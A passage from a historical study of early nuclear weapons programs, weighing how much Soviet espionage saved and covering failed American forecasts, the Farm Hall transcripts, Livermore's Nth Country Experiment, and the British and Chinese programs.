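The reports were less important for avoiding dead ends. The choice of gaseous diffusion did not affect the first bomb, and Kurchatov would have learned from the Smyth Report that graphite worked.

Espionage probably brought plutonium production forward by some months, and perhaps by as much as a year. This saving cannot simply be added to the time saved on the design. If the plutonium had come six months later and the design a year later, the test would have come a year later, not eighteen months. One to two years is therefore a believable estimate of the total time the spies saved, though most of it would have come from learning about implosion rather than from learning about plutonium in 1943.

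### Gordin's doubts

Gordin questions whether the spies saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) he argues that Soviet scientists spent so much effort checking and adapting the stolen material that it may have saved them no time, although it certainly reduced their uncertainty. He told the Carnegie Council that the Soviet Union had about 1,000 pages of very relevant spy material, all of it in English and much of it out of date. None of the drawings had a scale, so engineers could not tell how big the plants had to be. Beria set up several parallel laboratories to check the information. Gordin thought that Soviet scientists would probably have built a bomb without spies "in not much longer".

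He also told the audience that Fuchs and Hall had passed on only the basic idea of implosion, but Holloway says that Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of the bomb, and Ord calls the information very detailed. Holloway and Ord are probably right, since in 1992 the Russian atomic ministry still considered that description too sensitive to publish. A detailed description would have saved the designers much more work than a bare idea.

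Checking a design is also usually quicker than inventing one. An unaided team would still have had to test its charges, measure the critical mass and try out the assembled parts, so only the extra checks that Beria demanded because he distrusted the spies should be subtracted from the time saved. Gordin's conclusion is easier to defend on the grounds that the test had to wait for plutonium. The spies could therefore have saved the designers a year of work and still brought the test forward by only a few months.

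Gordin does not offer an estimate of his own. In his reply to Bernstein and the other reviewers, he wrote that he resists counterfactual reasoning and does not speculate in the book about how things could have gone differently. His remark to the Carnegie Council goes further than the book, but he did not say how long "not much longer" was.

Copying a proven design saved some time simply by reducing uncertainty. An original design might have failed its first test, and the team would then have had to find the fault and use more of its scarce plutonium. If the chance of failure was one in four and a failure would have caused a year's delay, the copy saved three months on average, even if both designs would have been ready on the same day. These numbers are invented, but Khariton reasoned in much the same way when he chose a bomb he already knew would work.

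Even a one-year difference could have mattered politically. Gordin says there is a lot of evidence that the Soviet test was a major motive for North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950, though he says this remains unclear without the North Korean archives. On the estimates above, without spies, the Soviet Union would probably not have tested a bomb by then.

### American forecasts, 1945 to 1949

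The error in American forecasts of the Soviet bomb is a poor measure of how much time espionage saved, because most of that error had nothing to do with spies. Five days before the first Soviet test, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a bomb, about four years too late.

The forecasts in the table come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which predates the agency, produced the CIA estimates.

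| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 6 years, so 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | Perhaps 2 years, so 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years, so 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA office | Between 1950 and 1953 |
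| December 1947 | CIA office | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 |
| 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, and possibly not before 1970 |
| July 1948 to August 1949 | CIA office | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 |

In the autumn of 1945, Groves gave three different estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, starting in September with up to ten years. Oppenheimer wrote in a 1948 letter that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Confronted with the letter at a security hearing in 1954, he called it a bad guess. British intelligence came somewhat closer with its estimate of January 1951.

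Part of the trouble was that forecasters who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, as Gordin notes. They also did not know when the Soviet project had begun, and they often failed to say whether they meant a first test or a usable stock of bombs. Some had an interest in the answer. The Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, preferred early dates, and the Navy preferred late ones.

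The error about uranium was more serious. By the end of the war Groves's organization controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but this was secret, so he could not use it to explain why he expected the Soviets to take 20 years. Few people had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly common. In June 1947 the CIA office estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and reserves of 2,200 tons of uranium. According to Shamberg's figures, mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe had delivered nearly 4,000 tons by the end of 1950.

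The analysts had evidence that their figure was too low. They calculated from the calcium shipments out of Bitterfeld that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and they inferred that it was building two plutonium reactors. They set this evidence aside because the estimated uranium reserves were too small to support such a project. Steury suggests that many of them, as scientists, were more comfortable with geological data than with reports from secret sources.

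Forecasters also misjudged Soviet industry, although Groves was right about many of the obstacles. Gordin points out that the shortage of uranium and the ruined factories slowed the Soviet project most. Groves failed to foresee how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice to overcome them. Holloway cites official figures from 1951 showing that more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium. The physicists came closer to the right date because they respected Soviet scientists and so expected a bomb earlier than Groves did, but they hadn't foreseen this effort either.

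Historians also disagree about how far the organization of American intelligence was to blame. Vince Houghton argues in *The Nuclear Spies* that the United States failed because it broke up the centralized system Groves had run during the war. The reviewers in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* are not persuaded. One of them, Timothy McDonnell, thinks access explains more, because American teams could enter German laboratories and question German scientists but could do neither in the Soviet Union. Others blame the exclusion of scientists from intelligence work after the war. That is hard to reconcile with Steury's account, in which the analysts following the Soviet bomb were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project.

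American forecasters made a separate mistake about espionage. Officials had known since 1943 or early 1944 that information was leaking from the Manhattan Project, but not how much. Groves knew the most about the leaks and, according to Gordin, seems not to have considered them in his forecasts at all. The CIA analysts did consider them, but concluded that the Soviets' lack of good ore canceled out any advantage from spies or German scientists. Their reasoning was sound, since a stolen design cannot speed up a program that is waiting for uranium, but their figure for Soviet uranium was wrong.

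Correcting that figure would have improved the forecast more than catching Fuchs would have. The United States tested a bomb 23 months after it started building its first production reactor. In June 1947 the analysts had evidence that Soviet reactors were under construction. If they had believed it and assumed the American pace from that date, they would have predicted a Soviet test in about May 1949.

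## Farm Hall and the Nth Country Experiment: physicists without plants

The Soviet project is a poor test of how much knowledge of feasibility helps on its own, because Soviet physicists also had stolen documents and the Smyth Report. Two smaller episodes isolate its effect better, although neither involved making fissile material. In August 1945, ten captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima while British officers secretly recorded their conversations. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists to design a bomb from published sources.

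### The claim that there was only one secret

A common claim is that the atomic bomb's only real secret was that it could be built, and that the United States gave this away at Hiroshima. The American government disagreed. On 9 August 1945 President Truman said on the radio that the bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world", and that Britain and the United States would keep its production secret until they had found a way to control it. In a briefing printed in Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, the weapon designer James Frank recalled a widespread postwar belief that the secret could reach another country "on a few pieces of paper". Frank thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

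On 6 August, the day of the bombing, the theorist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker made an early remark in the spirit of the "only secret" claim. He was one of the scientists held at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. He said at dinner that if the bomb was easy and the Allies knew it, "they know that we will soon find out how to do it", provided the Germans went on working. The remark appears in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Weizsäcker did not say that the bomb was easy, and moments later he doubted that it had anything to do with uranium.

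Later that evening Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of the captives, wondered what Stalin was thinking. He believed Soviet physicists could build a bomb too, because "there is not much to it if you know the fission." But he said everything depended on the method of separating isotopes, which was the largest part of the American project. Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, replied that the Americans and British were vastly superior to the Soviets at separating isotopes. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, annotating the exchange in The New York Review of Books, points out that hundreds of the best Western scientists had known about fission and still needed three years.

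The young American physicists in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s made a more modest claim. Their own account, printed in Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, lists "knowing that a bomb could be built" and the research published since 1945 as advantages they had over wartime Los Alamos.

None of these people claimed that the news alone would give a country a bomb. The news did prompt Stalin to begin his crash program, but it is less clear how much such news helps physicists.

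### What the Germans knew before Hiroshima

The German physicists already knew the principle. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, given in Berlin in February 1942, Heisenberg told senior research officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force". He added that a working reactor would produce element 94, now called plutonium, which was very probably just as explosive and could be chemically separated from the uranium. Kurchatov reached the same conclusion about plutonium 13 months later.

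The German scientists doubted that anyone could build a bomb during the war. In June 1942 they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years with the resources they had. The government let them continue small-scale reactor research. About a hundred scientists took part, and by the end of the war they still had no working reactor. They nevertheless believed they were ahead of the Allies.

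German intelligence did little to correct them. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a list of questions that Berlin sent to an agent in the United States shortly before February 1945, unaware that the FBI controlled him. Berlin asked where the Americans were making heavy water and how their laboratories protected staff from neutrons, but nothing about enrichment. Large graphite reactors were already running at Hanford. At Farm Hall, Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. Flerov had inferred from the same silence by 1942 that the Americans had a project, but the German scientists apparently had not.

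### The evening of 6 August 1945

Shortly before dinner, Major T. H. Rittner, the British officer in charge, told Hahn that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. Hahn told the others, and most of them did not believe it. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had fooled the authorities. Hahn had not expected a bomb for another twenty years.

At nine o'clock the German scientists heard the official announcement and accepted that the news was true. They then argued about why they had not built a bomb themselves, and much of the conversation was about labor and money. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, said that the Americans had used a hundred times as many people as the Germans had, and that Germany could never have spared the workers. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich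 Bagge, who had worked on isotope separation, admired the Americans for daring to risk so many millions.

They therefore learned from the broadcasts not only that a bomb was possible, but also how powerful the explosion was and roughly what the project had cost. But they still had to guess how the Americans had done it.

| Guess on 6 August | What the Americans had done |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg: a bluff, or a new chemical explosive | Used a uranium-235 bomb |
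| Karl Wirtz: enrichment by repeated diffusion | Built a gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge |
| Harteck: vast numbers of mass spectrographs, which sort atoms by mass | Enriched uranium by a similar electromagnetic method |
| Harteck and Wirtz: a photochemical process | Studied such processes but did not seriously pursue them |
| Walther Gerlach: element 93 from a reactor | Made element 94 in reactors for the Nagasaki bomb |
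| Hahn: an explosive first, reactors later | Started their first reactor in December 1942 |

Several of these guesses were good, but they were not enough for a government to choose which kind of plant to build. The Germans knew that some method worked and that it was expensive, but they could not tell which of their candidates it was. The Smyth Report, published six days later, was far more useful in this respect.

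### Heisenberg's two calculations

Before the official announcement, Hahn asked Heisenberg how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, reminding him that he used to say 50 kilograms and now said two tons. Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself.

When they were alone later that night, Heisenberg gave Hahn an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. A powerful explosion takes about 10<sup>24</sup> fissions, or eighty doublings of the chain reaction. Heisenberg pictured a neutron making eighty collisions and leaving each in a random direction. Such a path doubles back on itself, so after *N* steps of length *d* the neutron is typically only about *d*√*N* from where it started. Since the square root of 80 is about nine, Heisenberg concluded that the lump of uranium needed a radius nine times the distance between collisions, and said that it would weigh about a ton.

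Bernstein and Cassidy show in *Bomb Apologetics* that his arithmetic was wrong, and that on his own assumptions the lump would have weighed 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. His method was wrong too, because the lump only has to reach the critical mass, at which fission replaces neutrons as fast as they escape, rather than contain the whole eighty-step path. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a radius several times too large gave a mass hundreds of times too large.

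On 14 August, eight days later, Heisenberg gave the other captives a lecture in which he balanced the neutrons produced against the neutrons lost. He arrived at a critical mass measured in kilograms, reasonably close to the right answer.

Heisenberg had told Hahn that he had not worked this out earlier because "I never believed one could get pure '235'." He already knew the physics, and if that explanation is true, the news mattered because it gave him a reason to calculate. By the time he lectured, he had also had newspapers for a week, and the fact that an aircraft had carried the bomb was enough to rule out his first answer.

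But physicists could make the calculation without that news. Frisch and Peierls had done so in 1940, when nobody knew whether a bomb would work, although their figure was too low. At most, the news from Hiroshima prompted Heisenberg to ask a question that they had thought of on their own five years earlier. That prompt might have been important in 1940, but by August 1945 a German program would have needed enrichment plants much more than a better estimate of critical mass.

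### How historians read the transcripts

Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg was as confused as he sounded. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had made the calculation during the war, and they call it absurd to think he understood the bomb and hid this from Hahn. They think the Germans knew a few general principles but had solved none of the hard problems. Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg deliberately killed the German project. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg misunderstood critical mass throughout the war and would have built a bomb if he could.

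Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, say that Heisenberg knew the approximate critical mass all along. They show that a physicist could have calculated it from formulas in a report on reactors that he wrote in 1939 and 1940. They also attribute to him the estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms in an anonymous 1942 report to the German army. Hahn's memory of 50 kilograms also supports their view. They suggest that Heisenberg suspected hidden microphones and talked about tons to conceal how much the Germans knew, hoping to trade that knowledge later. They interpret the eighty-step estimate as a simplified picture for Hahn, who was a chemist.

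The argument about concealment is weak. When another captive asked about microphones in July, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. Eight days after supposedly hiding the right answer, he explained it to his colleagues in the same house. There was also little to gain from hiding the critical mass from the Allies, who had just used a bomb. Meyer and Schwarz concede that there is no hard evidence that he extended his reactor theory to explosives.

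Their evidence about the 50 kilograms is better. Bernstein accepts that somebody in the German project had produced a realistic number, but thinks Heisenberg did not know about it because the project was so badly coordinated. That does not explain why Hahn remembered hearing the figure from Heisenberg. Perhaps Heisenberg had once known a rough figure without deriving it, and could not defend it when the news made it important. This would fit his admission that he had never worked it out.

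The transcripts are harder to use as evidence of what the scientists had wanted. On the first evening Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not built a bomb because, on principle, they did not want to. Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Max von Laue, another of the captives, wrote in 1959 that the group had developed this version of events in conversations at the table, led by Weizsäcker, and that he had heard no ethical argument. The physicist Klaus Gottstein is more sympathetic and thinks Heisenberg was relieved that the size of the task spared him a moral decision.

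The record has gaps. The British transcribed only what seemed useful to intelligence, and apparently only the English translation of the August conversations survives. Wellerstein adds that some captives may have suspected there were microphones, and that others, including Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said very little that evening. So the transcripts are better evidence of what Heisenberg could calculate than of what all ten men knew.

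### The experiment at Livermore

In the early 1960s American officials worried that many more countries would build nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Analysts called this the Nth country problem, where N stood for whichever country came next. In the spring of 1964, a few months before China's first test, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore set up an experiment to find out how hard it was to design a bomb without secret information.

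The written purpose of the Nth Country Experiment was to see whether "a few well trained people" could, with modest effort, design a credible nuclear explosive. The yield had to be militarily significant, meaning that a small stock of such weapons would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics, began part-time work in May 1964. Robert Selden, a physicist doing his army service, joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson knew in outline that explosives could squeeze a bomb's core, but Selden could not remember hearing of implosion.

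The designers could use any unclassified source, and the laboratory's staff would run calculations and experiments for them on written request. Requests had to be in writing so that no expert could give away an answer by his reaction. The staff did not volunteer information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The law treated any bomb design as secret, even one drawn from public sources, so the designers needed security clearances for their own work.

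Under another rule, they had to assume that they could have any material made in any shape. The experiment therefore did not test manufacturing, which had caused much of the trouble at KB-11.

### Three person-years

The designers chose a plutonium implosion bomb. They wrote that they could have submitted a uranium gun-type design much sooner, but thought implosion had more potential and found it more challenging. Two of the laboratory's weapon physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, commented that a scientist might naturally choose that way, but the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results.

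Dobson and his colleagues had their first complete design in December 1965, after 19 months. They decided it needed further calculations, which they expected to take a month or two but which took most of 1966. The calculations gave them a much better understanding of how the bomb would behave. They later said they would have submitted the earlier type of design if they had known how long this would take. They delivered their final report in December 1966.

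The whole effort took about three person-years, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation. The writing also helped the design, because it forced the designers to clarify their ideas. The Manhattan Project, by comparison, took 220,000 person-years.

All the tests were simulated or small. The designers specified experiments, and the laboratory's experts calculated what the results would have been or supplied data. On 10 April 1967 the laboratory also "tested" the finished bomb design by calculation, and the overseeing committee baked a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club".

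### The laboratory's verdict

The Department of Energy blacked out the formal conclusions before releasing the 1967 report, but Frank told audiences at the time that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice of December 1967 called the result a "workable nuclear weapons design", according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had said the bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

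The detailed review was more critical. Eby and Germain used computer programs that the designers did not have, and their results disagreed with the designers' predictions. They wrote that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The laboratory evidently thought that the bomb would explode but that its designers could not reliably predict its yield. The yield might not matter much to a government that only wants a first test.

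Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) overstates the physicists' ignorance when it sums up the experiment as proof that "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb." Dobson had written a thesis on radioactive decay, and all three had a general idea of fission. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory was selective and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Headlines saying the group "built" a bomb are even less accurate, as Wellerstein's *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) points out.

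### Help and handicaps

The designers had help that a Soviet team in 1945 lacked. The open literature now described both gun-type and implosion bombs, two decades of research had covered explosives, shock waves and reactors, and the designers had computers. Weapon designers answered their questions. The rules limited these experts to unclassified methods, but they presumably knew which answers were plausible. Working inside a weapons laboratory may also have given the Nth Country designers hints. They kept a list of possible leaks, which included an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk.

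They also had handicaps. They could not discuss their ideas with other specialists, and at first they put off some requests for fear of looking foolish. A real program would have more people, who would work full time and learn from the parts they built.

The experiment cannot separate the value of knowing that a bomb works from the value of the literature, because the designers had both. Separating them would have required a second group with the same books but no knowledge of Hiroshima, and by 1964 no such physicists existed. The experiment also does not show how quickly Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb without spies, because the Smyth Report had left out implosion. It suggests that a stolen design of the 1945 type was worth much less in 1964 than in 1945, because a few capable people could by then work out much of it from published sources.

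### The plutonium they did not make

The laboratory also estimated what the Nth country would have to spend. C. R. Henry, who wrote that part of the report, found that plutonium would be the major expense. A reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people. Making the weapons would take a separate complex with about 400 more employees. Henry assumed that the country would buy whatever it could on the world market and put the complex inside an existing munitions site.

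These figures are low compared with the cost of Hanford, partly because Henry was pricing a small program in a world where firms already sold reactors. He did not estimate how long the plants would take to build. The Soviet Union took about 41 months from the start of its reactor design to the finished plutonium parts for RDS-1. Dobson and his colleagues, mostly working part time, took 31 months to produce a design and report. A country that started both tasks together and worked at these speeds would have had the design about ten months before the plutonium. Henry expected plutonium to remain the bottleneck once the plants were running, so the weapons complex would normally work only one shift a day.

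## Britain and China: former partners who built their own plants

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb on paper and never had to make plutonium. Britain was in a similar position at the end of the war. Its scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project and knew a great deal about bomb design, but the country had no production reactor or separation plant. China's partnership with the Soviet Union left it with most of an enrichment plant but no bomb design when the Soviet advisers went home in 1960.

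### What British scientists had and had not seen

Britain led the field at first. Ord points out that the Americans did not consider a uranium-235 bomb that uses fast neutrons, the only kind that works, for two years, until the British told them about it. But Britain could not spare the money and workers for large plants during the war. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt merged the two projects, with Britain as the junior partner.

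British teams then joined the American work on gaseous diffusion in New York and on electromagnetic separation at Berkeley. John Cockcroft ran an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal that designed reactors. The British group at Los Alamos included Rudolf Peierls, Otto Frisch, Klaus Fuchs and William Penney, a mathematician who later led the design of the British bomb. Penney watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane and surveyed the damage on the ground.

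Britain therefore had people who had worked on implosion themselves, which KB-11, the Soviet design bureau, did not. The British knew much less about plutonium production. None of their teams worked at Hanford, and the scientists who came home from the United States had not learned how to design a production reactor or how to extract and shape plutonium. The British had also taken no part in the work on the bomb's polonium component. The Soviet Union may have known more than Britain about that component, thanks to its agent George Koval.

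The British government expected the cooperation to continue. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that it would, but the agreement did not bind Truman, and American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it among naval papers, thinking "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project, referred to guns. In April 1946 Truman told the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he did not feel obliged to help Britain build an atomic plant.

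The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, ended technical cooperation. It barred Americans from giving "restricted data" to any foreign country, including allies. Congress was debating the bill when police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while working in Montreal, and his case helped make its terms stricter. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

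The act did little harm to bomb design because it could not take away what those scientists remembered. It did more harm to production, where Britain had the most left to learn.

### From the decision to the first plutonium

Britain decided to build the plants before it decided to build the bomb. On 18 December 1945 a cabinet committee approved a plutonium plant "with the highest urgency and importance". A different committee approved the bomb on 8 January 1947. The historian Margaret Gowing wrote that the decision "emerged" from general assumptions about Britain's place in the world, not from an immediate military threat.

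The scientists who had stayed in Britain wanted to enrich uranium, and those who had worked in the United States wanted plutonium. Britain chose plutonium because it was cheaper. A reactor and separation plant that could supply fifteen bombs a year would cost about £20 million, and a diffusion plant £30 to £40 million. Then Lord Portal, the wartime air chief who ran the project, heard that the Americans had almost completely shut down the Hanford reactors because neutrons were damaging the graphite. In May 1946 General Groves advised him not to build a reactor. Britain built reactors anyway, and later a diffusion plant as well.

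Britain had less trouble getting uranium than the Soviet Union had. Britain and the United States jointly bought up ore from the Belgian Congo, and by the end of 1946 Britain had received about 1,370 tons, enough to last until around 1950. It produced its first uranium metal at a new plant in October 1948. Its first two experimental reactors started in August 1947 and July 1948. British staff in Montreal had designed the second before they came home.

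Christopher Hinton, the engineer responsible for the production plants, first planned to cool the reactors with water, as at Hanford. But a reactor of that type could overheat dangerously if it lost its water, and the only sites remote enough were in the north and west of Scotland. By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Portal to use gas. Helium was the best gas, but it came mainly from the United States, and the 1946 act ruled out getting it from there. Hinton's staff therefore chose air, and builders started work at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, in September 1947.

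In 1948, after Washington had agreed to share a limited amount of information again, the American reactor expert Walter Zinn visited Britain and explained what was happening to the graphite. The British had to change the layout of blocks that workshops were already machining. Zinn had run such reactors, and the few facts he gave the British, which they could not have learned at Los Alamos, probably spared them a serious fault.

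The two Windscale reactors started in October 1950 and June 1951. They produced less than planned because the designers had made mistakes in their calculations.

Plutonium extraction went better, although the chemists had very little material. The Montreal laboratory had invented a new process and tested it by extracting 20 milligrams of plutonium from a Hanford fuel rod. After 1946 the chemists' only new supply was fuel from a Canadian reactor, which did not reach Britain until mid-1948. Engineers finished the separation plant on schedule in April 1951, and it ran well for twelve years. But it had no radioactive fuel to process until 25 February 1952. The first plutonium metal, cast on 31 March, was too impure for a bomb.

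### Penney's bomb and the wait for plutonium

Penney's team followed the American plutonium bomb as closely as it could. Penney had estimated in 1946 that he would need 220 people, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500. His specialists had to reproduce the American detonators, machine the explosive charges and cast the uranium parts, and the casting was harder than they expected. The weapons laboratory moved to Aldermaston, west of London, where builders did not hand over the plutonium building until April 1952. The polonium plant did not work until June.

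| British program | Date |
|---|---|
| Approval of plutonium plants | 18 December 1945 |
| Decision to build the bomb | 8 January 1947 |
| First reactor at Windscale | October 1950 |
| First plutonium metal | 31 March 1952 |
| Enough plutonium for one bomb | About 1 August 1952 |
| Test | 3 October 1952 |

Britain loaded the bomb, without its core, onto a ship for Australia on 5 June 1952, so the rest of the bomb was ready about two months before the plutonium deadline of 1 August. Waiting for the plutonium caused little delay, because the ships did not reach the test site until 8 August and the core followed by air. Windscale met the deadline only through extraordinary efforts, helped by design improvements that cut the plutonium needed by 15 percent.

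The design and the material were therefore ready at almost the same time, but the design may not have needed five years. KB-11 went from its first research to a test in about 28 months. Penney knew roughly when the plutonium would arrive and had no reason to be ready long before it. If Windscale had been due to deliver in 1950, he would probably have asked for his 500 people sooner.

### Why Britain took longer than the Soviet Union

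The Soviet Union tested a bomb 48 months after Stalin's decree of August 1945. Britain took almost 82 months from the approval of its plutonium plants, or 69 from the decision to build the bomb. Counting from the plants' approval, Britain took about 33 months longer than the Soviet Union. It fell about 24 of those months behind before the first Windscale reactor started, in the stage where wartime knowledge helped least. It lost the rest between the reactor's start and the test, which took Britain 24 months and the Soviet Union less than 15.

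The British project officially had a high priority, but other departments could still refuse its requests, whereas Beria could have settled such disputes in the Soviet program with an order. The Royal Air Force would not give up the first airfield officials chose for the weapons laboratory. Penney also had to fight another government establishment over 30 specialists and kept 25 of them.

The British program had limited money. Between 1946 and 1953 the production organization spent £72 million, the research laboratory at Harwell almost £27 million and the weapons laboratory about £9.5 million. At the exchange rates of those years, the total was between $300 million and $440 million, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost. Britain depended on American and Canadian loans, had hundreds of thousands of homes to rebuild, and in early 1947 had to stop factories for lack of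 coal. Still, it spent £600 million on defense in 1948 alone, and the government could have spent more on the bomb if it had been willing to take the money from other military forces.

Britain also had to recruit its workers, whereas the Soviet government could use prisoners. The British staff earned civil service pay, and Hinton accepted far less than his old employer, the chemical firm ICI, had offered him.

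Britain's timing probably owed more to its schedule than to any shortage. It aimed for late 1952 and met that target. It could wait because it had American protection, and for a time it seemed that it might get American bombs. In 1949 the United States offered to supply bombs if Britain gave up its own program. Britain refused but proposed storing American bombs on its soil under British control. Opposition in Washington and the arrest of Fuchs in February 1950 ended the talks. An earlier British bomb would also have had little military use, because the air force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953 but no aircraft able to carry them until 1955.

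First-hand knowledge still had some value. Penney's team had little time to spare in 1952, and if it had also had to discover implosion, the test might well have slipped into 1953 or later. But better knowledge of the bomb could have brought the test forward by at most two months, the time the design spent waiting.

Even experience with a method did not guarantee a smooth start. British scientists had worked on gaseous diffusion since before the Americans took it up, yet the plant at Capenhurst did not make highly enriched uranium until 1954. (Shamberg's date of 1956 for British mastery of the method seems too late.) The works that supplied Capenhurst's uranium gas used an untried process and needed a redesign.

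### China's decision and Soviet training

China started with far fewer scientists. One of the most prominent, Qian Sanqiang, had worked in Paris for more than a decade under Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. In 1951 Irène Joliot-Curie gave a Chinese chemist ten grams of radium for China's research, according to the Nuclear Museum.

In October 1954 Mao Zedong asked Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, the request surprised Khrushchev. He advised Mao to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor. On 15 January 1955, after geologists had found uranium in China, the Communist Party leadership approved a weapons program.

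For the next two years the Soviet Union helped only with prospecting and peaceful research. It built the reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing, and Chinese physicists worked at a new international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. In May 1957 Evgeny Vorobyev, a close colleague of Kurchatov, arrived in Beijing with about a dozen specialists. The main physics institute then had about 60 nuclear physicists. When Vorobyev left in November 1959, it had 6,000, according to its former head, who was probably also counting technicians.

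Khrushchev went much further in October 1957, when the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, and the uranium gas to start the plant. Shen and Xia think he was repaying Mao for political support against rivals in Moscow.

### The sample bomb that never came

China received some help with design. Soviet weapon scientists lectured in Beijing in 1958 on the physics of the bomb, its explosive charge and its casing. Their superiors let each of them discuss only the part he had worked on in a Soviet bomb of 1951, and rejected a proposal to share a newer one. The Chinese therefore got a general account of a working bomb, but not the drawings.

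The teaching model was supposed to supply those. In April 1958 Khrushchev wrote that it would come soon. That summer China shelled an island held by the rival government in Taiwan without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to regret the promise. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom, then objected to its security. According to a Russian account that Shen and Xia cite, the model sat in sealed railway cars under guard for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send it.

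On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery so as not to endanger talks on a nuclear test ban. It added that the delay would do no harm, because China needed at least two more years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the bomb data until then. The argument was self-serving but sound, since China did not have weapon-grade uranium until four and a half years later. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

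### A second-hand enrichment plant

Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, recounts that the Chinese delegation went to Moscow in April 1956 intending to make plutonium, because enrichment was expensive and used a lot of electricity. During the talks, the delegates decided that they also needed an enrichment plant, which eventually supplied the uranium. The Soviet side was surprised, but two days later it offered diffusion machines it had just retired, which needed only modest repairs.

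China thus avoided the hardest part of building such a plant, which was making thousands of machines that did not leak. Construction began in spring 1958 at Lanzhou, on the Yellow River. By late 1959 the Chinese ministry could see that the Soviet experts might leave, so it rushed the work to learn as much as possible from them first. Builders finished the main hall on 18 December and installed the first machines nine days later.

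The five specialists who were installing equipment at Lanzhou left on 8 July 1960, and by 23 August every Soviet adviser in the nuclear industry had gone. Many took blueprints with them. Only nine of the thirty industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised were complete.

The Chinese official history, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), describes the Lanzhou plant as basically complete, with most of its equipment. But Zhang calls it incomplete and reports that installation continued until November 1962. That continued work suggests that he is right, though most of the machines may well have been on site. Builders had finished little more than the foundations of the plutonium reactor. The ministry suspended the reactor and put all its resources into Lanzhou. China used uranium in its first bomb because the Soviet Union had nearly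 finished delivering the uranium plant.

### Finishing the plant and the design alone

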